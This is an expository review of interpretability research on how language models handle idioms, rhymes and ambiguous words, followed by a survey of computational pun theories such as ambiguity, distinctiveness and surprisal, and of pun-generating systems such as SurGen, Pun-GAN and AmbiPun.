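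Haviv and colleagues concluded that models retrieve memorised idioms in their early layers, although in the larger GPT-2 this step lasted until layer 20 of 36, more than halfway through. They also removed most of the feed-forward output from up to three neighbouring layers of the smaller GPT-2. Removing it from the first layer changed every prediction, while removing it from the upper layers rarely changed any. They tested only memorised idioms, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first layer matters more for idioms than for other text.

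This study covered only an idiom's wording. Translation is a better test of meaning, because the model has to express one reading in another language. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) had models translate about 37,000 English sentences into seven European languages. The sentences contained 1,482 idioms, used figuratively in some sentences and literally in others. A program labelled a translation "word for word" if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, and "paraphrase" otherwise.

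The models translated 76 to 82 per cent of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language. Some of these translations were correct, because languages share some idioms. German also has "Hand in Hand". Still, the models seem to have usually treated an idiom like any other phrase.

When a model paraphrased an idiom, the idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence than they did in literal uses. Dankers and colleagues took this to mean that the model was processing the idiom more as a single unit. They had expected the idiom's words to attend more to the rest of the sentence, because the surrounding words show whether the use is figurative.

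To test whether this affected the translation, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal values which idioms it would paraphrase. They then removed the information the classifiers had used. This turned 27 to 40 per cent of an idiom's paraphrases into word-for-word translations, depending on the language. For instance, a Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a phrase about disagreeing to one about eyes.

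A comparison in the same study makes this result less convincing. When the researchers instead removed information about how common the idiom's words are, 27 to 34 per cent of the paraphrases changed. Much of the effect may therefore come from any change to the numbers, rather than from removing information about figurative use.

### Measuring two readings of one idiom

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced the figurative and literal readings of an idiom through the same model. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers.

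Researchers took 245 idioms whose literal meanings people had rated as plausible in a 1993 psychology study. They put each idiom in a sentence that stops just before a word that would show which meaning is intended, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word could be "old" or "sick" if the man is going to die, or "angry" or "mad" if he is going to kick a pail.

To list such words for each idiom, the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They compared the larger model's scores for every possible next token after the two paraphrases. The 20 tokens that scored highest after the figurative paraphrase relative to the literal one became the figurative list, and the 20 that scored highest the other way round became the literal list.

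The figurative score, F, is the total probability that the tested model gives to the 20 figurative words, and the literal score, L, is the total for the 20 literal words. The researchers measured how much an intervention changed each score:

ΔF = F after the intervention − F before it

ΔL = L after the intervention − L before it

If the figurative words had a total probability of 0.50 before a knockout and 0.20 after it, ΔF would be −0.30.

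Some of the word lists are poor indicators of whether the model reads an idiom figuratively or literally. For "They were up the creek because they were a", the figurative words include "new", "small" and "day", and the literal ones include "family" and "group". The scores for a single idiom are therefore not very reliable, though averages over 245 idioms should be more so.

### Retrieval in the early layers

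Oh and colleagues first knocked out parts of each layer at the idiom's tokens, replacing their output with the average over all idiom sentences. Knocking out attention in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Knocking out the feed-forward networks in layers 0 to 2 had a similar effect. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts at these tokens made almost no difference.

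These layers might be necessary for reading any sentence, so the researchers repeated the knockouts on the paraphrases. The feed-forward network in layer 0 mattered for all the sentences, but the knockouts in layer 1 did much more damage to the idioms than to the paraphrases. This is good evidence that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the early layers suppress the literal reading, but the evidence for that is weaker. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so when the figurative words lose probability, other words have to gain it. The literal words are obvious candidates, even if nothing suppressed them before.

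The researchers then looked for individual attention heads whose removal lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. Of the top 20 heads, 14 were in layers 0 and 1. They then copied the activity of these heads and of the early feed-forward networks from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase about kicking a container. This raised the figurative score by an average of 0.17 and lowered the literal score by 0.29. Copying the activity of randomly chosen components changed both scores by less than 0.01.

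That comparison was a weak test, because only one of the 20 randomly chosen heads was in layers 0 and 1, and the knockouts had already shown that later layers barely matter at these tokens. Choosing random heads from the same early layers would have better tested whether these particular heads are special. The results also varied widely between idioms; the rise of 0.17 had a standard deviation of 0.49.

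### Two routes to the output

The model makes its prediction at the last word, "so". Information about the idiom can reach "so" directly, when "so" attends to the idiom's tokens, or through "because", which attends to the idiom and passes information on to later words.

To study the indirect route, Oh and colleagues patched the numbers at "because" with numbers from one of the paraphrases. To study the direct route, they patched the idiom's tokens and then restored the original numbers at "because", so that only the direct route carried the change. These are the largest average changes they found in any layer:

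| Route | Numbers inserted from | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The researchers conclude that the direct route favours the literal reading and the route through "because" favours the figurative one. The figures support the conclusion about the direct route. Replacing the literal information on that route caused a loss of 0.25 for the literal words, while replacing the figurative information caused a loss of only 0.10 for the figurative words. For the route through "because", the corresponding losses are almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.10.

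Some separate evidence suggests that "because" favours the figurative reading. After layer 4, the model's activations at that word resembled the meaning of the figurative paraphrase more than that of the literal one. But this resemblance doesn't show that the model uses the information. It is probably safest to conclude that both routes carry both readings and that the direct route leans towards the literal one.

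### The effect of earlier context

Oh and colleagues then preceded each idiom with a sentence that pointed to one reading. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests that the man is dying, while "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests that he is about to kick something. They kept only the idioms for which the context shifted the model's predictions toward that reading, and repeated the knockouts. The table gives the largest changes in the early layers.

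| Part knocked out | Context | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Figurative | −0.62 | +0.66 |
| Feed-forward | Literal | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Attention | Figurative | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Attention | Literal | −0.32 | +0.16 |

The model evidently retrieves the figurative reading even when the context is literal. A score can't fall below zero, so the figurative words must have had an average probability of at least 0.33 after contexts like the one about the vending machine. This may help explain why much larger models, such as GPT-5.2 in the MIDI test, often read an idiom figuratively when somebody uses it literally, although nobody has traced those errors inside GPT-5.2.

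After a literal context, knocking out attention in layers 3 to 7 instead raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one. These layers therefore seem to correct the reading that the earlier layers retrieved. The researchers also made the idiom's tokens attend to the other context sentence in place of the real one. This changed the predictions mainly in layers 2 to 6 when the original context was literal, but had an effect from layer 0 when it was figurative.

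The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All three models retrieved the figurative reading early, had routes that favored different readings, and used attention in somewhat later layers to take account of a literal context.

### Searching for the connections that matter

Oh and colleagues' knockout experiments show where a model retrieves an idiom, but not how it combines the idiom's words. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examines this for eight common idioms in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

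Gomes compared each idiom with versions that use near-synonyms and lose the figurative meaning. "That was a piece of cake" can mean that something was easy, but "That was a slice of cake" can't. Gomes used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, to compare the model's numbers at the last word of each sentence with its numbers for "That was easy". By layer 4, the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered versions, so the figurative meaning was present in the model's numbers by then.

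The next step was to find which connections between components produce this difference. Gomes adapted an existing search method that works backwards from the chosen layer and tests one connection at a time:

1. Run the idiom sentence, but replace what passes along one connection with what passes along it in the "slice of cake" sentence.
2. Measure how much the similarity to "That was easy" changes.
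3. If the change is smaller than a set threshold, usually between 0.004 and 0.008, leave the replacement in place. If it is larger, restore the connection and keep it as part of the circuit.

The circuit is the set of connections that remain. Gomes repeated the search with other replacements, such as "chunk" for "piece" and "pie" for "cake", and merged the results into one circuit for each idiom. The exact boundary of a circuit is partly arbitrary because, as Gomes acknowledges, setting the threshold involves some judgement.

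Most of the important exchanges of information between an idiom's words happened in layers 0 to 2, and nearly all of them happened at the idiom's last word. The last word makes sense as the location because "a piece of" can continue in many ways, so the model can't identify the idiom until it reaches "cake". The figurative meaning then emerged in roughly layers 3 to 5.

### Idiom heads and augmented reception

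Some attention heads appeared in several of the circuits, and Gomes calls them idiom heads. The clearest case is head 0 in layer 2. It had a large effect on six of the eight idioms, including "kicked the bucket", "under the weather" and "pulling your leg", but didn't appear in the circuits for "a piece of cake" or "rocket science".

A head could handle several idioms by detecting something that all idioms have in common. To test this, Gomes examined what determines which tokens the head attends to. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each earlier token. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a score. The higher the score, the more strongly the current token attends to the earlier one.

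If the model marked all idiom words in the same way, "bucket" should attend to "hit" as strongly as to "kicked", because "hit" also belongs to an idiom ("hit the sack"). The scores for the matching pairs were much higher:

| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction, a pattern of numbers that its key words share and other idioms' words mostly lack. The same head can therefore process many idioms, but it has to learn each one separately.

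The name "idiom heads" may still be too specific. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average score with "kicked" was 66, barely below the idiom's 72. This head seems to respond to kicking any sort of bucket, and other parts of the circuit have to distinguish the idiom from similar phrases. The study also didn't test familiar phrases that aren't idioms, such as "opened the door". A head that links any pair of words that often occur together would produce much the same results.

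Gomes also describes an effect called augmented reception, in which early processing of an idiom makes its words attend more strongly to each other in later layers. In "a piece of cake", the early layers change the query at "cake" so that a head in layer 2 attends more to "piece" than it would to "chunk". Even replacing "the" with "a" in "kicked the bucket" changed the query at "bucket" for a head that attends strongly to "kicked". Gomes suggests that this saves effort, because the model can attend to other words when no idiom is present, but the study didn't test this.

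### How far the findings go

Both studies find that small models retrieve familiar idioms within the first few layers, using a limited number of attention heads. They used different models, measures and replacement numbers, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. The shared finding also fits Haviv and colleagues' results on memorised wording.

Oh and colleagues measured what the model was likely to write next, but did not work out how individual heads recognise an idiom. Gomes studied the heads in detail, but did not test whether the circuits affect the model's output or how they respond to context. Oh and colleagues' experiments directly support Gomes's suggestion that the model keeps the literal reading available until it has enough context.

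The interventions warrant some caution. The average of a model's activity for 245 different idioms doesn't correspond to any real phrase, and the later layers may react to it in ways they never would to ordinary text. One of Oh and colleagues' results could be a sign of this. In figurative contexts, a knockout raised the literal score by as much as 0.66 on average across the idioms, even though the context was still there and should have kept the literal words unlikely. Gomes's swaps use numbers from real sentences, which is probably safer, but mixing two sentences can still produce combinations that neither would produce alone.

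Similar concerns apply to most research of this kind. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) cites recent evidence that plausible-looking findings can appear even in networks with random weights. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on which sentences researchers pair and how they measure the change.

The results also may not fully apply to other models and other expressions. The largest model in either study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models probably have. Oh and colleagues also classified every reading as figurative or literal, although an idiom can have several figurative meanings. They note that "break the ice" can mean starting a conversation or easing tension, and they can't distinguish these meanings with their scores.

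The most important limit is that all the idioms tested were familiar. Their early retrieval looks like recall, as one would expect for a phrase like "kick the bucket". Fresh metaphors have no stored meaning, so they may need more processing in the middle layers. Running the same experiments on invented idioms defined in the prompt, such as "wink at Pringles", would be a good way to test this.

### Planning a rhyme

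The most detailed research on how models process wordplay internally concerns rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had planned "rabbit" in advance or chose it only when it reached the end of the line.

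Researchers trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks that breaks the model's activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model was more likely to end the line with "habit", and it changed the line's earlier words to fit.

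The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, it wrote of shelves "lined with stories, vibrant and green". This shows that the model can write towards a word researchers have chosen, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

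In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that this evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they took the average difference between the model's numbers for lines with the two endings and added it at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one.

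The researchers also tested whether the earlier words in the second line make the intended rhyme more likely. They deleted the first line, which contained the word to be rhymed with, and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

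Some of this could happen without the model picking a particular word in advance. In most of the models, the intervention worked mainly at the last word of the first line, where it may only change which sound the model matches. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that larger models generally have information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they patched the activations there, only Gemma 3 27B often changed its rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the time. The other models kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* similarly concludes that models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

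Like a rhyme, a pun can require preparation. To end a sentence with "for sail", a writer needs to have mentioned both a boat and a purchase. A pun needs a word with the right sound, as a rhyme does, but it also needs earlier words that support two meanings. Evidence that a model plans rhymes therefore doesn't show that it plans puns, even if it knows how the words are pronounced.

### Both senses of a pun word

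No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to examine how a model represents both senses of a pun word. Research on puns, including Zangari and Marcuzzo's, tests models' answers rather than their internal processing.

The closest research is on ordinary ambiguous words in sentences that support only one sense. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters, the models' internal representations of the shared word differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, but their predictions for the next word differed most in the final layers.

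Patching suggested that the late numbers still determined the model's output, even though they looked more similar. However, some of the sentence pairs seem badly suited to this test. For example, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank". These models read from left to right, so their numbers for "bank" are the same in both sentences, and swapping them would change nothing.

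If the main result is right, researchers can't tell whether a model has separated two senses just by measuring how similar its activations are. They would need to intervene on the activations, for example with the pun "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me" and two similar sentences, one in which "hit" can only mean a blow and one in which it can only mean a realisation. Researchers could patch the activations for "hit" from each sentence in turn into the pun, then ask the model to explain the joke. If the model normally represents both senses, each patch should remove one of them from its explanation.

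## Theories of what makes a pun work, and generators built on them

Many psychologists who study puns start from incongruity theory, which holds that people find something funny when they see it in two ways that don't fit together. The theory doesn't specify how to measure a misfit. In *The Funny Thing About Incongruity* (2013), Kao, Levy and Goodman proposed two measures, ambiguity and distinctiveness, and tested them against people's ratings. They published a larger study, *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns*, in 2016. Several later pun generators use the same ideas.

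### Ambiguity and distinctiveness

In the model, a reader sees "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out" and has to decide what the sentence is about. The reader has only two options, one for each spelling of the ambiguous word. Either the magician is pulling an animal out of a hat, or he is tearing out his hair in anger.

The model ignores grammar and word order. It assumes that each content word either reflects the topic or is filler. A filler word is as likely as it would be in any other text, while a word that reflects the topic is more likely if it is related to that topic. For each word and each meaning m, the important quantity is how many times more likely the word becomes when the sentence is about m:

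r = P(word | m) / P(word)

The reader doesn't know which words are filler, so the model gives the two possibilities equal weight. Each word then multiplies the support for m by the average of 1 (filler) and r (not filler):

P(m | sentence) ∝ P(m) × (1 + r₁)/2 × (1 + r₂)/2 × …

P(m) is how common the meaning is in general, and ∝ means "proportional to". The model rescales the results for the two meanings, m₁ and m₂, so that they add up to 1. Ambiguity is the entropy of these two probabilities, which I'll write p₁ and p₂:

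ambiguity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂)

It is 0 when the reader is certain of one meaning and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when both are equally likely.

Ambiguity isn't enough to make a sentence funny. "I went to the bank" is ambiguous, but it isn't a joke. Kao and colleagues argue that different words in the sentence also have to support the two meanings. In their model, the probability that a word reflects the topic, given meaning m, is:

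q = r / (1 + r)

Distinctiveness measures how much these probabilities change when the reader switches from one meaning to the other. The researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and add up its values in both directions. In this model, the total is a sum over the words, and each word contributes:

(q under m₁ − q under m₂) × ln(r under m₁ / r under m₂)

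A word that is equally related to both meanings contributes nothing.

### A worked example

Take "I bought a boat because it was for sail", with invented numbers. Suppose "boat" is nine times as likely as usual in a sentence about sailing, and "bought" is nine times as likely as usual in a sentence about a sale. Suppose also that r is 1 for the other two pairings and the two meanings are equally common. The calculation leaves out the printed word "sail" for now.

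"Boat" multiplies the support for sailing by (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and "bought" multiplies it by (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For selling, "boat" gives a factor of 1 and "bought" a factor of 5. Both meanings have a support of 5, so each has a probability of 0.5 and the ambiguity is 0.69.

"Boat" reflects the topic with probability 0.9 if the sentence is about sailing and 0.5 if it is about selling. It therefore contributes (0.9 − 0.5) × ln 9 = 0.88 to distinctiveness. "Bought" contributes the same, for a total of 1.76.

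The table compares this pun with three other sentences. In the last sentence, "shop", "discounted" and "stock" are each nine times as likely as usual when the topic is a sale.

| Sentence | Probability of the sailing meaning | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I bought a boat because it was for sail | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.76 |
| I bought a lamp because it was for sail | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
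| It was for sail | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The shop discounted its stock for the sale | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.64 |

"It was for sail" has maximum ambiguity, but no words support either meaning. The sentence about the shop has the highest distinctiveness, but it isn't a pun. Three of its words are relevant if it is about selling, and none of them are if it is about sailing, so the two sets of relevant words differ a lot. A high score on one measure is therefore not enough to identify a pun.

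The full model also counts the printed word, which supports its own spelling. Suppose "sail" is nine times as likely as usual in a sentence about sailing. The boat pun's ambiguity then falls to 0.45, while the lamp sentence's rises to 0.69 because "sail" and "bought" now balance each other. The boat pun still has the higher distinctiveness, at 2.64 compared with 1.76. So distinctiveness can separate a pun from a near copy that has lost the joke, though ambiguity may not.

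### Testing the measures on people

Kao and colleagues tested the model on 235 sentences. Sixty-five were homophonic puns, mostly from the website Pun of the Day. Another 40 were "de-punned" versions, in which an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had changed one word to remove the joke. The other 130 were dictionary example sentences containing either the pun word or the alternative word.

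To estimate r, the researchers had 200 people rate how closely pairs of words were related, such as "magician" and "hare". Another 100 people rated how funny the sentences were. These are the scores for one group of sentences, with funniness adjusted so that 0 is about average:

| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magician pun | 0.57 | 3.41 | 1.71 |
| The same sentence with "professor" in place of "magician" | 0.58 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
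| A plain sentence about a hare running through fields | 0.06 | 2.79 | −0.40 |
| A plain sentence about the hair on people's heads | 0.00003 | 3.92 | −0.34 |

The pattern is similar to the invented example's. Changing the magician to a professor hardly affects ambiguity but lowers distinctiveness, and the plain sentence about hair is the most distinctive of the four.

Across all 235 sentences, funniness correlated with ambiguity at 0.33 and with distinctiveness at 0.21. Together, the two measures accounted for only 14.5 per cent of the variation in funniness. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose two of the model's settings to fit the same ratings. The sentence types also differed far more in funniness than in either measure, so the measures leave out much of what people notice when they recognise a pun.

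The 2016 study covered 435 sentences. According to Linglib, an online library that records linguistic studies in a formal language, puns scored significantly higher than other sentences on both ambiguity and distinctiveness. Among the puns, ambiguity had almost no correlation with funniness (0.03), but distinctiveness did predict which puns people found funnier.

This makes sense if a pun requires ambiguity. Once both meanings are plausible, balancing them more evenly may not improve the joke. Supporting each meaning with different words could still help, because the reader has more to connect.

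### Surprise beside the neighbouring words

Neither measure accounts for word order. He, Peng and Liang (2019) argue in *Pun Generation with Surprise* that it matters. In one of their examples, somebody has swallowed food colouring and says, "I feel like I've dyed a little inside." The words next to the pun word make the reader expect "died". The food colouring, mentioned much earlier, explains why "dyed" also makes sense.

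Their measure compares the probabilities of the two words in a given context:

S(context) = −log [P(pun word | context) / P(alternative word | context)]

This equals the surprisal of the pun word minus the surprisal of the alternative word. The local score, S_local, uses only the two words on each side of the pun word, here "like I've" and "a little". The global score, S_global, uses the whole sentence. The researchers then divide one by the other:

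S_ratio = S_local / S_global

The ratio is set to −1 if either score is negative, because a negative score means the pun word is the more expected of the two words in that context.

Suppose "died" is 1,024 times as likely as "dyed" given only the neighbouring words, but only 4 times as likely given the whole sentence. Taking base-2 logarithms gives a local score of 10 and a global score of 2, a ratio of 5. If the speaker had swallowed some water instead, the earlier words wouldn't favour "dyed", so the global score might also be 10 and the ratio only 1.

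Dividing the local score by the global score makes the measure unstable when the global score is close to zero. With a local score of 10, a global score of 0.1 gives a ratio of 100, but a global score of −0.1 gives −1. A small change in the model's probabilities could therefore move a sentence from the top of the ranking to the bottom. He and colleagues capped extreme values in their analysis, which limits the very large ratios but doesn't prevent the drop to −1 when the global score turns negative.

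### How well the scores match funniness ratings

He et al. tested their measure along with ambiguity, distinctiveness and unusualness. Unusualness is high when a language model assigns a sentence a low probability, even after adjusting for how common its words are.

Crowd workers rated the funniness of 130 sentences on a seven-point scale: 33 puns from SemEval-2017, 64 ordinary sentences, and 33 "swap-puns", in which the researchers had replaced the pun word with the word it plays on. For example, they changed "bovine" to "divine" in "Yesterday a cow saved my life—it was bovine intervention". The researchers also used 398 rated sentences from Kao and colleagues' later work.

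The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and human ratings of funniness. A value of 1 would mean that the two rank the sentences in the same order.

| Measure | Puns and ordinary sentences, SemEval | Puns and ordinary sentences, Kao | Puns and swap-puns, SemEval | Puns only, SemEval | Puns only, Kao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal ratio | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
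| Ambiguity | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distinctiveness | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Unusualness | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Ambiguity and the surprisal ratio did about equally well when the set included ordinary sentences, but only the surprisal ratio correlated significantly for puns and swap-puns. It should do well on this second comparison, because the other two theoretical measures, as He and colleagues calculated them, don't depend on which of the two words is printed.

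Among puns alone, distinctiveness was the only measure with a significant correlation. The surprisal ratio's correlation of 0.26 comes from only 33 puns and could easily be due to chance. It fell to 0.08 on the 141 puns in the other set. So the measures are more useful for identifying puns than for judging how good they are.

Distinctiveness had no clear relation to funniness for the mixed SemEval sentences. He et al. suggest that this is partly because they estimated word relatedness with a program, while the original study used human ratings. Their sentences were also longer, averaging 20 words instead of 11, which gave the program more chances to find accidental connections. Distinctiveness can also be high for ordinary sentences.

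Disagreement between raters also limits how well any score could predict their ratings. The average correlation between two workers' ratings was only 0.3, even after the researchers removed ten workers who agreed with nobody. Averaging five ratings per sentence reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

### From "hair cut" to "hare cut"

Programs wrote puns long before these measures existed. *Machine humour* (Binsted, 1996) describes JAPE, which produced question-and-answer riddles and was tried out on children. It used rules to find words with suitable relationships and fixed templates to turn them into a riddle, such as "What do you call a murderer with fiber? A cereal killer." A later program, STANDUP, extended this approach for children with complex communication needs. The templates guaranteed a recognisable joke structure, but every joke had to fit one of them.

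SurGen, a system built by He and colleagues to produce more varied sentences, edits ordinary sentences from BookCorpus, a large collection of e-books. They didn't train a model on puns because no collection was large enough, and a model that imitates existing jokes is unlikely to write original ones.

Suppose that the pun word is "hare" and the alternative word is "hair". SurGen works in three steps:

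1. **Retrieve.** It looks for sentences that contain "hair" exactly once, preferably near the end. One might be "The man stopped to get a hair cut."
2. **Swap.** It replaces "hair" with "hare". The neighbouring word "cut" still makes the reader expect "hair", so the pun word is surprising there.
3. **Insert.** It replaces the first noun or pronoun with a word related to "hare", such as "greyhound". This gives "The greyhound stopped to get a hare cut."

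The third step makes "hare" less surprising in the sentence as a whole. To find related words, SurGen uses a simple model that learned which words tend to occur five to ten words apart. This distance favours words that share a topic over words that commonly stand next to each other.

The new word also has to name the same kind of thing as the word it replaces. In "Each person must pay their fare share", "passenger" can replace "person", but "ship" can't. SurGen checks this with WordNet, a database that organises words by their senses.

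SurGen never calculates the surprisal ratio. The researchers found the ratio too unreliable to guide writing, so they built the idea behind it into the editing steps. An improbable sentence may be creative or just nonsense, and a language model's probabilities don't show which.

### How often the edited sentences worked

The researchers generated sentences for 150 pairs of words. Five crowd workers judged whether each sentence was a pun, and workers also rated its funniness and grammar from 1 to 5. One comparison system adapted a 2018 neural network by Yu and colleagues, and another retrieved an ordinary sentence containing the pun word. The human-written puns came from SemEval.

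| Method | Judged a pun (%) | Funniness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a sentence with the pun word | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Adapted 2018 neural network | 9.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Retrieve and swap | 27.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| SurGen: retrieve, swap and insert | 31.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| SurGen with a grammar step | 28.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Human writers | 78.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

SurGen's success rate was more than three times that of the neural network, but well under half that of human writers. Most of its success came from swapping in the pun word, such as "hare" where a reader expects "hair", which raised the rate to 27.0 per cent. Adding a related word raised it by only another 4.4 points and made the grammar worse.

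This doesn't necessarily count against the theory, because SurGen often carried out the third step badly. One output was "That's because negotiator got my car back to me in one peace". Negotiators are related to peace, but the sentence needs "the" before "negotiator", and peace negotiation doesn't fit sensibly with getting a car back. In the 50 failures the researchers examined, the main difficulty was finding a starting sentence that suited both the pun word and the related word.

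They also tried repairing the grammar with another neural network, which rewrote the words around the inserted one. It could turn "negotiator am just a woman" into "the negotiator is just a woman", but it tended to replace rare words with common phrases, which sometimes removed the word that supported the pun. On average, neither the grammar nor the success rate improved.

Workers gave SurGen's sentence a higher funniness rating than the human-written pun for 16 of the 150 word pairs (10.7 per cent). Some of the human puns were weak, though, including one about a dairy that averaged 1.5 out of 5.

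Yu and colleagues took a similar approach in 2020. Their system, as Loakman and colleagues describe it, chooses words that support the incongruity and then rewrites a sentence under explicit positive and negative constraints. This gives it more freedom than replacing one noun at a time.

### One sentence for two senses

The surprisal ratio doesn't work for homographic puns. If the pun word and the alternative word are both "hit", their probabilities are always equal, so the local and global scores are both log 1 = 0 and the ratio is undefined. SurGen's swap would also leave the sentence unchanged. Programs that write homographic puns therefore need to represent the two senses separately.

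In 2018, Yu and colleagues built the first neural network for generating puns. They trained it on Wikipedia text to write a sentence containing a given word in a given sense. To write a pun, at each step it multiplies the probability of the next word under one sense by its probability under the other, and keeps the word sequences with the highest scores. It starts from the pun word and writes backwards to the beginning of the sentence, then forwards to the end, so the pun word can appear anywhere.

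Multiplying the probabilities has an unfortunate effect. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the pun word is "bat" and the system is choosing among three words.

| | cave | innings | old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat, the animal | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Bat, for hitting a ball | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Product | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.000025 |

"Old" easily scores highest, although it is related to neither animals nor sport. A good pun needs words that support each sense, as "cave" does for the animal and "innings" for the sport, but each of these words is very unlikely under the other sense. The method therefore favours bland words that fit both senses. In Kao and colleagues' terms, it is designed for ambiguity and tends to lose distinctiveness.

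The 9.2 per cent success rate is not a fair measure of how well Yu and colleagues' system wrote homographic puns, because He and colleagues had adapted it to homophonic puns, treating the two words as two senses, and retrained it on e-books. For "flour" and "flower", it wrote "Go, and if you are going on the flour", which is not a complete sentence and contains no pun. Yu and colleagues' own human evaluation covered fluency, coherence and readability, according to Su and colleagues, but not whether the sentences worked as puns.

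Pun-GAN, which Luo and colleagues published in 2019, extends this system with a second network that predicts which sense of the pun word each sentence uses. The writing network receives a reward when the sentence supports both senses, and it is trained to increase that reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct examples.

The reward is close to Kao and colleagues' idea of ambiguity, and it has the same weakness. The second network can be unable to determine which sense a vague sentence uses, even when the sentence gives a reader no reason to think of either sense. Loakman and colleagues report that Pun-GAN tended to write generic sentences that were ambiguous but not good puns. A 2020 successor, AFPun-GAN, used a different kind of network to write the sentences but kept the same general approach.

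### Supplying words for both senses

AmbiPun, by Mittal and colleagues (2022), addresses this problem by choosing the supporting words first. It is based on the idea that a pun's ambiguity comes from the context rather than from the pun word.

A pun generator needs to find two senses of a word and context that fits them. In "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", an example from Su and colleagues, "interest" can mean money paid on a loan or savings, or curiosity or enthusiasm. "Banker" supports the first sense, and "I lost" fits both. A program given only the word "interest" and told to be ambiguous might never mention a bank.

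AmbiPun enters definitions of the pun word's two senses into a reverse dictionary, which returns words that match each definition. It then finds context words for each sense by extracting them from existing sentences, looking for words with similar meanings, or prompting GPT-3. Finally, it gives the pun word and context words to T5, a Google language model that Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned to turn keywords into sentences. T5 can produce much more fluent sentences than SurGen's editing rules, and it doesn't need training on puns.

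Human judges considered 52 per cent of AmbiPun's sentences successful puns, which Loakman and colleagues describe as significantly better than the results of the systems it was compared with. One of these was GPT-3, which wrote puns directly from the two senses and an example. At that time, choosing the context words in a separate step worked better than having a large model do the whole task.

AmbiPun's 52 per cent and SurGen's 31.4 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the two systems wrote different kinds of puns from different words, and different people judged them. Homographic puns may also be easier to write, because readers don't have to think of a word that isn't printed. But the improvement over systems designed only for ambiguity fits the finding that distinctiveness matters for funniness.

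### Combining the theories

By 2022, separate methods existed for the two kinds of pun. Tian and colleagues proposed a single framework for both that builds in ambiguity, distinctiveness and surprise. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on e-books and jokes to write the sentences, and used BERT as a classifier.

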